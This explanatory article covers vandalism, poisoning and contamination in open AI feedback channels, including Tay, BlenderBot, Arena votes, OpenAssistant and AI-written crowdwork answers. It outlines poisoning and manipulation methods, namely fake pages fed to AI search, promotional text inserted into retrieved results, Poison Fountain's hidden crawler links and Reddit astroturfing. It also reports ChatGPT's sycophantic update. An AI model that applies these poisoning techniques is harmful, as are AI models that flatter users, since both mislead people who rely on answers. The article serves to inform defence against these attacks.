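# Vandalism and Contamination in Open Human Feedback Channels for AI

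## What an open feedback channel is

An open feedback channel is any way for the public to submit data, ratings, votes or messages that an AI system learns from or acts on, or that count towards its ranking against other systems. The organisation or person that runs the channel is the host. Anyone who submits something through it, paid or unpaid, is a contributor, and the host does not select who contributes. Some channels are websites with millions of visitors, and others are a pair of buttons under a chatbot's answer.

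A host would want such material because of how chatbots are made. A chatbot is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Prediction alone does not make a good assistant, so developers train the model further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. The developers first train the model on sample answers written by people or other models. Then they give it questions, score its answers, and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

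Nobody knows how to write a formula that scores how good an answer is, but people can tell a better answer from a worse one far more easily than they can write a good one. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as a main reason why human judgments work so well as training data. Developers need a great many of these judgments, and they can pay for them or ask the public to provide them.

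### Four kinds of channel

The most laborious kind of channel collects whole conversations. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build a freely available chatbot, ran a website where one person wrote a question, another answered it as the assistant, and others labelled the messages for quality or ranked competing answers. Volunteer moderators checked what the labellers flagged. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 volunteers took part. The dataset holds 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. A small number of very active people supplied a large share of it.

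Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, like those under ChatGPT's answers, require much less of a contributor. But according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation around a rating, even when the user has opted out of training. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also stores the whole related conversation when a user presses one of its buttons.

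Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, collects votes comparing pairs of AI answers. A visitor types a question and sees replies from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor then votes for one reply, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. By late June 2026, Arena had collected more than 82 million votes.

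In a live chat, the contributor writes to an AI agent, a language model that operates a computer by itself, and the agent may carry out the contributor's request. The AI Village is a public project in which several agents share a group chat and pursue goals such as organising an event. From April to August 2025, any viewer could write in that chat. Binksmith recalls in *How the AI Village works* that some viewers helped the agents, while others sent them on errands or trolled them.

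### Why hosts choose openness

Cost is the most obvious reason to use an open feedback channel. Lambert estimates that a small contract with a commercial supplier of human ratings costs about $500,000. OpenAssistant's volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks without pay, and companies donated the computing power.

Public access matters more to researchers outside the large companies. In *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) argue that companies use their users' conversations to improve their own models, while open research falls behind because it has no similar resource. Most public datasets are not updated after release, although models and people's tastes change, and individuals cannot add to them, which may also limit their variety. ShareLM provides a free add-on for the Chrome browser. Once installed, it copies a volunteer's conversations on ChatGPT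 and certain other chat sites, with any thumbs ratings, into a dataset anyone can use.

The ShareLM collection holds over 2.3 million conversations with more than 40 models, but that total is weak evidence that volunteers will contribute many conversations to an open channel. It includes several datasets that other people had gathered, and one of them, WildChat, has over a million conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also concede that the ShareLM add-on does not yet have many users.

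Open channels can also make feedback more realistic. Paid annotators follow written guidelines, and Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, doubt that their judgments match the priorities of everyday users. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, let visitors ask their own questions so that the questions would stay fresh and resemble those people really ask chatbots. They found that the visitors' votes still agreed well with those of expert raters.

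The evidence that open channels bring variety is more mixed. The conversations behind Chatbot Arena's first 240,000 or so votes were in over 100 languages, but 77% were in English. Among the OpenAssistant contributors who answered a survey, 89.1% were men, and the median age was 26. An open channel also only reaches people who hear about it, and Spanish was unusually common in the OpenAssistant dataset because well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning had publicised the project.

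### What happens to a contribution

A written conversation can serve directly as a training example. The developer adjusts the model to make the contributor's answer a more likely reply to the question, so if the answer is false, the model is trained to imitate it. Such an entry is easy to remove until the host exports the data for training. OpenAssistant's moderators could delete a single message or everything by one user, and the project kept the deleted messages on file but left them out of the training data. However, deleting a message also meant removing every reply beneath it, however good.

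Ratings usually affect a model indirectly. People can't rate every answer a model might give, so developers use human ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how a person would score an answer. Meta did this with the heart reactions that people leave on answers from its Meta AI chatbot. Only about one answer in a thousand got a heart, but Han and colleagues chose a million examples so that a tenth of them had one. Each example contained an answer, the conversation before it and a label for heart or no heart. The reward model learned from these to estimate an answer's chance of getting a heart. When the team trained the chatbot, they scored each new answer using this estimate and separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a test with real users, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version trained with no weight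 on hearts.

Because of how the examples were selected, an answer with a heart counted, by simple arithmetic, about 110 times as heavily in the training set as an answer without one. A heart left as a joke therefore had much more influence than its rarity would suggest. Han and colleagues did no major filtering of this data. They kept adversarial examples and relied on the safety score to limit unsafe behaviour. A developer who later finds a bad rating can still remove it and refit the reward model, provided the chatbot's own training has not yet begun.

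Preference tuning is any further training that makes a model more likely to give answers people rated well and less likely to give answers they rated badly. It does not always require a reward model. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, one method Lambert mentions, trains the model directly on single answers marked good or bad. A false rating then affects the chatbot directly, and the developer has no reward model to inspect first.

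Training spreads an entry's effect over a vast number of a model's internal settings, so the entry no longer exists there as a separate item. The strict standard for removal is a model indistinguishable from one that never trained on the entry. *Position* (2026), a paper on what "machine unlearning" should mean, says large models can rarely meet that standard. Retraining from scratch would meet it, but *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of removal methods, judges this computationally infeasible in most cases.

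The position is somewhat better for feedback, because it tends to enter late in training. A developer who kept a copy of the model from before the tuning can remove the bad entries and tune again. One tuning run at Meta used 256 high-end processors for a day or two, which a large company can repeat but a volunteer project probably cannot. A cruder remedy, which doesn't require identifying the bad entries, is to return to the older model and lose the whole update. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update that drew partly on thumbs ratings had made ChatGPT sycophantic, or too eager to please. The rollback took about 24 hours.

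Arena uses pairwise votes to give each model a Bradley–Terry score, a strength rating fitted so that the gaps between scores match, as closely as possible, how often one model beats another. Only votes cast before the models' names appear count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Removing bad votes is fairly simple, because a host that keeps the individual votes can leave some out and recalculate the scores. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2025 the site strengthened the step that limits the influence of repetitive conversations. Recalculating doesn't help a customer who has already picked a model from the old ranking. It also may not affect every copy of a vote, because the site passes some feedback on to model developers, according to LMArena's *Learn how your votes power transparent AI progress*. One contribution can therefore both count in a ranking and help to shape a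 model.

A message to a live agent can affect its very next action, because the text that an AI Village agent works from at each step includes recent chat messages. The host can delete the message a minute later but can't recall an email the agent has already sent because of it. The message can also influence the agent after it has left the chat. Binksmith explains that an agent writes down what to remember roughly every 40 actions and keeps those notes even when its goal changes.

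### Degrees of openness

"Open" and "minimally moderated" are matters of degree that depend on whether contributors need an account, whether anyone reviews an entry before it takes effect, and who can delete it.

ShareLM requires no registration and assigns each user a random number, but it doesn't release conversations immediately. Each conversation stays on the volunteer's own computer for 24 hours, during which the volunteer can delete it. A program then removes names, addresses and phone numbers, and the project's staff check the data by hand before each release. Anyone can still ask for a deletion after a release, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues warn that somebody has very likely saved a copy by then.

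OpenAssistant also reviewed entries before they reached a model. A message disappeared automatically once several users had marked it as spam, and moderators, whom a host authorizes to remove entries or exclude contributors, could act alone. In 2024, Chatbot Arena relied on software that flagged about 3% of requests as unsafe, and Chiang and colleagues had begun to look for internet addresses with abnormal patterns in votes already cast.

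In a minimally moderated channel, contributors need no lasting identity, entries take effect before a person has looked at them, and hardly anyone has the job of removing them. A host can also let everyone delete entries, as on a page that any visitor may edit. Visitors can then remove good entries as quickly as bad ones.

### Four problems

Contamination is the presence of entries that the host did not set out to collect, whether or not anyone meant to cause it. Contamination that a contributor causes on purpose is vandalism, and vandalism meant to make a trained model behave in a particular way is feedback poisoning. Much contamination is unintentional, as when people misread instructions, press the wrong button or paste in machine-written text. Research papers sometimes blur this difference by using "troll" for anyone who submits bad data, deliberately or carelessly, and "helper" for anyone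 who tries to submit good data.

The other two problems concern the people around the entries. A self-appointed corrector fixes, flags, overrides or argues against other people's entries, even though the host never gave them that role. Responsibility is unclear when nobody can say who has the authority to remove an entry or who is accountable for its effects.

Suppose a town library puts a chatbot on its website, with a public feedback page. Visitors can rate the chatbot's answers, write better ones, and edit or delete what others have written, all without an account. Every Friday night a program tunes the chatbot on whatever the page contains. Ten people use the page in the first week.

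Five of them give honest ratings and sensible answers. Marek writes that the library has closed for good, hoping that the chatbot will repeat it, so his entry is both vandalism and feedback poisoning. Joan means well, but she pastes in another chatbot's answer on late fees, and the fee in it is made up. Dev gives a thumbs-down to a correct answer because the late fee annoys him. He and Joan have both contaminated the page without meaning to. Ruth, a regular at the library, notices Marek's entry and deletes it. She then rewrites two of the honest answers because she finds their wording sloppy, and gets the Saturday hours wrong in one of them. Nobody asked her to do any of this, so she is a self-appointed corrector.

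On Thursday Marek puts his entry back. Tom, the tenth visitor, sees it and writes to the library. The library refers him to the contractor who built the page, and the contractor replies that the content is the library's responsibility. On Friday night the program runs. By Monday the chatbot is telling people that the library has shut, and the staff go back to the previous week's version. They would like to keep the good entries for the next attempt, but the page has no provenance, meaning no record of who submitted or changed an entry and when. They can find Marek's entry by reading the page, but the invented fee and the wrong Saturday hours look like everything else on it.

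## What vandals submit and how common they are

### Microsoft's Tay

The best-known attack on a chatbot by the public took place on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft had released Tay, a bot that imitated a young American woman, and anyone could write to it. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that the bot would get smarter the more people chatted with it, IBTimes UK reported in *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within a day Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

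Microsoft launched Tay on a Wednesday and apologized that Friday, according to Vanian's *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). Peter Lee, the company's head of research, promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. A spokesperson had already blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", in a statement quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*.

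Only part of the popular story that Tay learned bigotry from the public is well documented. Users could tell Tay to repeat a sentence, and some had it repeat slurs, which required no learning. According to eWeek, Tay went on to produce offensive posts of its own. It may have picked up the material for these from users that day, or it may have drawn on the text Microsoft used to build it. Harvard D3's *TayTweets with Trolls*, an essay on a Harvard class site, states as fact that Tay refined its model using people's replies, but Lee's apology contained no technical account that would confirm this.

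A host needs to know whether its model was repeating words on command or whether users' messages have changed it. The host can stop repetition on command by removing one feature. If messages have changed the model, the host has to find them and train the model again.

### How much of the input is bad

BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022, provides better evidence of how common vandals are than Tay's one day online. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, had three crowdworkers, people paid to do short online tasks, judge each message in a sample from visitors. The majority called 31% of the messages bad. Of these, 42% were rude or inappropriate, 35% were off topic or ignored the bot, 21% were nonsensical or incorrect, and 2% were bad for other reasons. Rude or inappropriate messages therefore made up about 13% of the sample.

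Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) report the same 31% in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They describe a labelled set of 527 messages from 81 conversations, though neither team explicitly says that the 31% comes from this set. If it does, the figure is rough, because messages from the same conversation tend to be similar and a few abusive visitors could shift it by several percentage points.

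The workers answered the question "Is the last message a good response?", which is a poor test for vandalism. Visitors get a "no" if they change the subject, misunderstand the bot, or ignore its last message because it made no sense, while a calm, relevant lie gets a "yes". Even the 13% isn't a count of vandals, since some people are rude to a chatbot because it annoyed them.

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), a larger follow-up, reported similar results. Crowdworkers rated 7,172 human messages from the same website and judged 33.6% bad and 10.3% inappropriate. The team also labelled a conversation adversarial if an automatic safety filter had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and just over a quarter of 227,637 conversations met that test. This threshold is low, since an average conversation had 23 messages, including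 the bot's, and two flagged messages were enough to exceed it.

In the "standard" conversations, crowdworkers rated 24.6% of the human messages bad but only 4.8% inappropriate. Most of these bad messages were just clumsy conversation. In the adversarial conversations, crowdworkers rated 54.5% bad and 23.0% inappropriate.

People who were rude to BlenderBot often seem to have rated it honestly. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers approved of 80.9% of the answers that visitors had liked, but only 35.6% of those that visitors had marked as off topic. Xu and colleagues infer that much of this feedback was genuine. Likes were less informative in these conversations, where crowdworkers approved of liked answers about 4 percentage points more often than unrated ones, compared with 7 points in standard conversations. Even so, a host that discarded every rating from rude visitors would lose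 much useful data.

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) made a much larger count in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, although the conversations date from 2023. They ran two automatic detectors over 1.5 million English messages sent through Chatbot Arena and a related demonstration site. One was a list of hostile phrases and patterns, and the other was OpenAI's moderation tool for toxic content. In total, 4.96% of the messages were flagged by at least one detector.

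Most of those flags were not for abuse of the model. When the moderation tool alone flagged a message as harassment or hate, the chatbot was the target only 8.1% of the time. Usually the person was asking for something offensive, such as a racist joke. Zeng and colleagues used a language model to check samples of the flagged messages, then corrected a narrower count for false alarms. They estimate that users mistreated the chatbot in 0.90% of messages, for example with insults, threats or attempts to force it to break its rules. They also checked 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found four that a detector should have flagged. That sample is too small to correct the estimate, but it suggests the detectors missed a lot.

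The crowdworkers counted anything rude or inappropriate, while Zeng and colleagues counted only mistreatment of the chatbot. The sites also attracted different visitors, so the drop from 13% to 0.9% doesn't mean that people had become more polite. Ju and colleagues expect trolls to differ from one deployment to another, and cite the contrast between Tay and XiaoIce, Microsoft's chatbot in China.

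*ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from several chatbot platforms, has a toxicity rate of 2.9% for user messages. The rate for WildChat, whose hosts gave people free access to GPT models in return for their conversations, is 6.05%. The share is far higher for whole conversations. WildChat's hosts removed 1.54 million conversations as toxic from its latest release, almost a third of the total, which left 3.2 million in the public version, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). Part of the gap exists because a conversation has more chances than a single message to include something toxic. Automated traffic may explain some of the rest, because *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) documents huge spikes in WildChat's daily conversations and leaves out everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid them.

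A toxic message isn't necessarily vandalism either. Someone who asks a free chatbot for a pornographic story probably just wants the story. All of these tests would also probably miss polite vandalism, such as Marek's notice in the library example that the library had closed. We can therefore learn a fair amount about rudeness from the measured rates, but almost nothing about deliberate falsehood.

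### Amusement, testing and gain

These counts don't cover people's reasons, but some patterns in the data hint at them. Zeng and colleagues found that jailbreaks, messages designed to make a model ignore its rules, were concentrated at the start of conversations. Insults and threats built up later, and hostility was more likely just after the chatbot had apologised. The jailbreakers seem to have planned their attempts in advance, and many of the people who sent insults had probably lost patience.

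Ju and colleagues take the word "troll" partly from Shachaf and Hara's *Beyond vandalism* (2010), a study of Wikipedia trolls. It found that the trolls were motivated by boredom, attention seeking and revenge, and treated the encyclopedia as entertainment. The people who abused Tay seem similar, as do some of the viewers who trolled the agents in the AI Village.

Other people want to test what a system will do. They often reuse existing prompts. The phrase detector flagged 6,403 jailbreak attempts in the Arena data, but only 2,199 of the texts were distinct. Arena invites people to test models, so a jailbreak there is hardly an abuse of the site. The jailbreak becomes a problem if a developer later trains on the conversation as if it were an ordinary request.

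Some tests happen outside the chat window. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes making a web page that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. The writer made up the whole ranking and put themselves first. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating it. Despite Schneier's title, this probably involved no training. Many chatbots search the web before they answer and summarise what they find, so a false page can change an answer within hours without any change to the model.

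Companies exploit the same weakness to sell products. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported that peptide sellers had been spamming the Reddit forum r/biohackers. Peptides are compounds some people inject to build muscle or recover from injury. Jacobs, in *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*, relays the moderators' account of the method. Someone posts a vague, tempting question, such as whether vitamin D deserves the hype. People argue, the thread becomes popular, and brand names appear in the replies. The accounts have ordinary-looking histories, and some belong to real people whom the companies pay or reward. The moderators now confine peptides to weekly threads, which also restricts honest members.

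Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* (2026) describes a test by Cornell Tech researchers of how little text such a campaign needs. They invented products and inserted about 13 words of promotion into search results that an AI research tool had already retrieved. The tool then mentioned the product in 38% to 51% of its answers. Because the researchers posted nothing on live websites, these figures don't account for the chance that moderators would remove a real comment or that the tool would fail to find it. An AI developer can have a similar commercial motive to rig leaderboard votes.

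### Protest poisoning

Some people submit false material because they want AI systems to work badly. An anonymous Reddit user founded r/poisonAI, a forum for this purpose, in January 2026. By August it had 34,000 members according to Exame's *Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário* (2026), and 46,000 according to Gray's *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The founder told Exame that they created it only out of hatred of generative AI. Members post absurd claims in the style of news, such as a ruling that a vanilla soy latte is legally a three-bean soup.

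Their best-known success came in June 2026, when Search Assist, the AI feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo, showed users the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Members of the forum had written that JD Vance had bitten and infected the president. A fake local news site, WKNA49, then ran the story. Search Assist cited that article alongside an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist, and corrected the answer.

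This was another failure of search. Teddy Ferdinand, a security specialist cited by Exame, says the model may have worked exactly as designed, because it summarised the false pages it was given. Ferdinand also argues that such systems can treat repetition as confirmation, although ten pages with the same story may all derive from one post.

Another of the forum's inventions was less successful. Members wrote an obituary for a "Dr. Poi Sonai", a pun on "doctor poison AI". Google's AI answer gave details about him but described him as a fictional character and an internet meme.

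Poison Fountain is a more ambitious project, intended to damage the models themselves. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported its launch in January 2026. The project gives website owners links to hide in their pages. When an AI company's crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, follows one of these links, it downloads code full of deliberate errors. The organisers reportedly work for large American AI companies. They regard machine intelligence as a threat to the human species and want to "inflict damage" on it. It is unclear whether they have damaged any model. Landymore could not tell how many websites would join or whether AI companies would filter the code out.

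Reddit and the websites in Poison Fountain differ from channels built to collect feedback. Reddit's members write mainly for each other, and AI companies then copy or search their posts. A false rating or correction in a feedback channel can influence a model more than a false post in a training set, because it joins a much smaller pool and the developer treats it as a human judgment. The host of a feedback channel can also require accounts, keep records and refuse entries, whereas DuckDuckGo can't decide who posts on Reddit. The protesters have so far shown that they can mislead a search feature, which is weak evidence that they could retrain a chatbot.

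### Is it civil disobedience?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change law or policy. He expected people who do it to accept the legal consequences.

Protest poisoning has some of these features. It is nonviolent, and many of the people involved sincerely believe that AI companies have wronged them by taking their writing without permission or payment. They have few other ways to put pressure on such large companies. Poison Fountain's organisers argue that regulation can't stop a technology that has already spread around the world. Commenters on the technology forum Hacker News argue more modestly that poison makes it more expensive to take data without asking, which gives companies a reason to pay for clean data instead. One adds that even a temporary setback for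 AI would allow time for other action.

However, much of the activity is not public in Rawls's sense. The founder of r/poisonAI and the Poison Fountain member who spoke to the press are both anonymous, and Poison Fountain works by hiding its links. The member called the project a "weapon", which sounds more like sabotage than an appeal to the public. It's hard to accept the legal consequences anonymously, and it's often unclear whether anyone has broken a law, since people may generally publish nonsense on their own websites.

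Poisoning can also harm people who have no say in how companies build AI. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of "collateral damage". Someone who asks about a medicine may get an answer based on a joke. Large companies can also afford better filters than volunteer projects can, so the poison may do the most harm to the developers the protesters object to least. Even that harm may not last, as another commenter on Hacker News argues that developers can use any publicly available poison to train filters against it.

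The civil disobedience argument is most convincing for stunts like the rabies story. The forum's name makes its purpose clear, the claim was ridiculous, and the result alerted the public to a real weakness in AI search. The argument is much less convincing for code that website owners hide from view in the hope of breaking a model. It is weak for a feedback channel run by volunteers, because nobody has taken anything from the contributors and anyone who objects to the project can stay away.

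### What attracts vandals

Anonymity makes vandalism easy. Shachaf and Hara found that Wikipedia's trolls acted alone and hid their identities, and a channel without accounts lets someone return after every deletion, as Marek did. But lasting accounts don't stop everyone. The peptide sellers' helpers on Reddit had accounts with long, respectable histories, because a company can pay for the time it takes to build them.

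A visible reaction rewards the vandal. Tay answered in public, so users could see at once whether a trick had worked and show it to others. A thumbs-down usually goes into a database without any visible response. In BlenderBot's adversarial conversations, visitors used the feedback buttons on about 3.1% of the bot's messages, compared with 5.0% in standard conversations. This is only weak evidence that people looking for a reaction prefer the chat to the buttons, because BlenderBot also reacted to a thumbs-down by apologising.

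Vandalism is more rewarding with an audience. Tay's vandals had one on Twitter, and r/poisonAI has tens of thousands of members ready to enjoy a successful hoax. Press coverage then brings in more people. Gray's article about the group appeared in an advertising trade publication, whose readers have their own reasons to learn the technique. Robbie Fordyce, a media researcher at Monash University, told Gray that what one side sees as poisoning might be a brand campaign to the other.

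A second essay on the Harvard class site, Harvard D3's *Tay*, suggests that Microsoft may have encouraged misbehavior by presenting Tay as entertainment, and that a shared purpose such as advancing AI research might have drawn a smaller, better-behaved crowd. But BlenderBot 3's cover page described the research and required visitors to accept the terms before chatting, and Xu and colleagues still classed about 30% of participants as adversarial or toxic.

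## Contamination without bad intent

An open channel can fill with wrong material even without vandals. In the library example, Joan was trying to help when she pasted in another chatbot's answer about late fees, and Dev's thumbs-down was a sincere complaint about the fee. Larger projects have had both problems. They have also found that a few keen contributors can supply so much of the data that it no longer represents everyone else.

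### ChatGPT's answers in OpenAssistant

ChatGPT was already popular when OpenAssistant asked volunteers to write a chatbot's replies by hand, and some of them pasted in ChatGPT's replies instead. In its guidelines, the project told volunteers not to copy text from other sources without editing it, and mentioned ChatGPT by name. According to Kilcher and colleagues, the project banned anyone it caught and deleted their contributions. It also searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model" and removed messages containing them. Volunteers filtered out some other generic answers by down-voting them.

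Kilcher and colleagues admit that these measures couldn't remove everything and that the data may need more filtering. A phrase search catches only people who pasted text without reading it. Someone who changed a few words of a ChatGPT answer could also reasonably think they had followed the guideline.

The site's rewards may have made pasting from ChatGPT more tempting. Replying as the assistant earned more points than writing a question because it took more effort, and the points counted towards leaderboards. An answer could earn extra points if other volunteers ranked it highly, and a progress bar encouraged people to write at length. ChatGPT could produce a long, polished answer in seconds. A volunteer who used it may have believed they were giving the project better data.

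A pasted answer can be correct, but if its source is undisclosed, a developer may train a model on ChatGPT's mistakes and habits of style while believing that they came from people. The dataset also includes 8,576 machine-written messages that are less of a worry because the project disclosed them and counted them separately.

### How common AI-written answers are

Kilcher and colleagues give no estimate of how much ChatGPT text remained. Better measurements exist for crowdwork platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where people earn small sums for answering surveys and labelling data. AI developers use these platforms too. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers through crowdwork. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed AI-written answers in their data. Fifty-eight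 had used such studies to evaluate models' output, and 38 had used them to train models.

The most direct evidence comes from workers' own chat histories. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, studied 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. They had donated their ChatGPT histories to an earlier, unrelated study and later agreed to share their Prolific records. The team identified ChatGPT conversations that overlapped with a Prolific task and had a language model judge whether ChatGPT had helped with an answer. The model's judgments agreed fairly well with human ones on a sample of 100 submissions.

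Workers used ChatGPT to help with 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1%. That share did not detectably rise between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68.4% of the workers used it for at least one submission, most of them did so rarely, and often for only part of a task.

The 1% could be too low, because about three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services, whose records the team didn't collect. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the study was a regular ChatGPT user. Even so, it is more trustworthy than self-reported figures. When Sehgal and colleagues asked a separate group of Prolific workers, only about 11% said they had ever used AI to help with a study. But about 63% of that group used ChatGPT weekly, and if those weekly users behaved like the 408, the true share would be at least 43%.

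About half of the assisted submissions included a choice, a rating or an exact answer that came from ChatGPT. Feedback channels collect many ratings and votes, and AI use is hard to see in them. A vote for answer B looks the same whoever chose it, without the recognisable style that a pasted paragraph may have. Prolific's AI detector checks only open-ended questions. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) singles out preference labelling, in which people choose the better of several answers, as a task where AI use is especially worrying because the purpose is to collect human judgment.

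Other studies have found much higher rates of AI use. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and recorded what people copied, pasted and typed. They suspected AI use if someone copied text from the survey and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, pasted at least once for every open-ended question, or admitted using AI. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk.

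With about 50 people in each group, 8% is only four people. That figure also counts people on one survey with several written questions, while the 1% covers every kind of task, so the two Prolific figures are compatible. The gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance. Some of it may come from organised groups rather than individuals who wanted help, because about 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses and none of the Prolific participants did.

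These rates don't transfer directly to a volunteer project, because volunteers have no fee to earn by finishing quickly, although OpenAssistant's volunteers did earn points. But people outside crowdwork also use AI to write their answers. Velutharambath and colleagues recruited researchers through mailing lists, social media and email for a survey about AI-written answers, and nine of the 155 participants admitted that AI had filled in some of their responses.

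### Whether attention checks still catch them

An attention check is an easy question or instruction, such as "select 'disagree' below", that catches people who click without reading. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that used a language model to complete surveys by itself. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials.

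Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing a check is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a real platform, which may track a member's devices and behaviour over time. They also object that Westwood does not distinguish people who ask a chatbot for help from programs that work alone. The distinction is sound, although one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the answer.

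Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, provide the best evidence on how many such programs answer online surveys. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five tests worked well, and each flagged over 40% of ordinary commercial agents but under 2% of the people. The attention check wasn't among the five. The most effective test looked for unusual typing, such as an unnaturally even rhythm or too few keystrokes for the length of the answer. Others used instructions in transparent text, which agents read but people can't see.

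Zhang and colleagues then ran the survey on seven platforms. On Prolific, 6% of respondents failed at least one of the five tests, which was not significantly different from the 2.4% who failed in person. On MTurk, 41% failed. Rothschild and colleagues therefore seem to be right about Prolific, but their reassurance doesn't apply to every platform.

One agent did get past the typing and hidden-text tests, because its designer knew the tests in advance and could practise. The agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with about 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. That would deter anyone doing it for the money, but might not deter someone who wanted to change the result.

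Zhang and colleagues warn that their tests may miss people who use a chatbot to improve their own answers, which is closer to what happened at OpenAssistant. Xu and Malkin found that a traditional check still had some value for detecting these people. They asked a multiple-choice question about a paragraph in the survey. The leading chatbots answered it easily, but only 67.4% of suspected AI users got it right, compared with 90.9% of everyone else. Xu and Malkin suggest that some people used a chatbot for the questions that needed written answers and clicked through the rest without reading. If so, the check caught their carelessness, and a more careful person with a chatbot would have passed.

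Questions with no single right answer also separated the groups. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 suspected AI users chose a scientist, most often Alan Turing, compared with one of the other 153 participants. Those 153 more often named a relative or friend. This kind of clue may not last, because a new model could give different answers.

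Completion time is a poor guide to whether a participant used AI. Of the 44 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had seen AI-written answers, 28 had treated unusually fast completion as a sign of AI use. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. The difference was not statistically significant, but the survey gives no evidence that AI users finish early.

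### A few people with most of the votes

Entries can also mislead when people wrote all of them sincerely. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the values and interests of OpenAssistant's most active users were probably over-represented in the data.

Little is known about who those users were. The reported 89.1% male share and median age of 26 come from 270 replies to a form that the project announced on its Discord chat server, so they describe about 2% of contributors. Active volunteers were more likely to see and answer the form. The form also counted each person once, but some people contributed far more to the dataset than others, so even a perfect survey of contributors wouldn't show whose views the data expresses.

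Suppose 1,000 contributors to a website cast 10,000 votes on whether they prefer long or short answers, and 5% of the contributors cast 60% of the votes. Those 50 enthusiasts average 120 votes each, while the other 950 average about four. If the enthusiasts choose the long answer 80% of the time and everyone else chooses it 40% of the time, long answers get 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64% of the votes. If each person counted equally, long answers' share would be 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 40% = 42%.

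The host would conclude that the public likes long answers, even though most of its contributors prefer short ones. The large number of votes would also make the host too confident. If each person repeated one fixed opinion, these 10,000 votes would be about as reliable as a poll of 136 people with one vote each.

Combining several people's judgments doesn't necessarily solve this. OpenAssistant was configured to collect three rankings of each set of answers, which the project merged into one. If enthusiasts supplied 60% of all rankings, spread randomly across the sets, they would supply at least two of the three rankings for about 65% of sets.

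A host that knows who cast each vote can average each person's votes and then count everyone equally, which would recover the 42%. However, this gives more power to anyone who opens several accounts, and it may reduce the influence of the people who know the guidelines best. No calculation can recover the opinions of people who never visited the site.

How much harm this does depends on the question. If the enthusiasts and everyone else agree, as they may about whether a sum is correct, it doesn't matter who votes most. Kilcher and colleagues compared one of their models with ChatGPT on tests of political leaning and found their model's answers more balanced and varied. They call the result very preliminary, but it is a reason not to assume that a narrow group of contributors always produces a narrower model.

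### Honest ratings of the wrong thing

A host can have a representative group of honest people and still draw the wrong conclusions from their feedback. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The update made the model flatter people, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. By April 27 OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and it began to withdraw the update on April 28.

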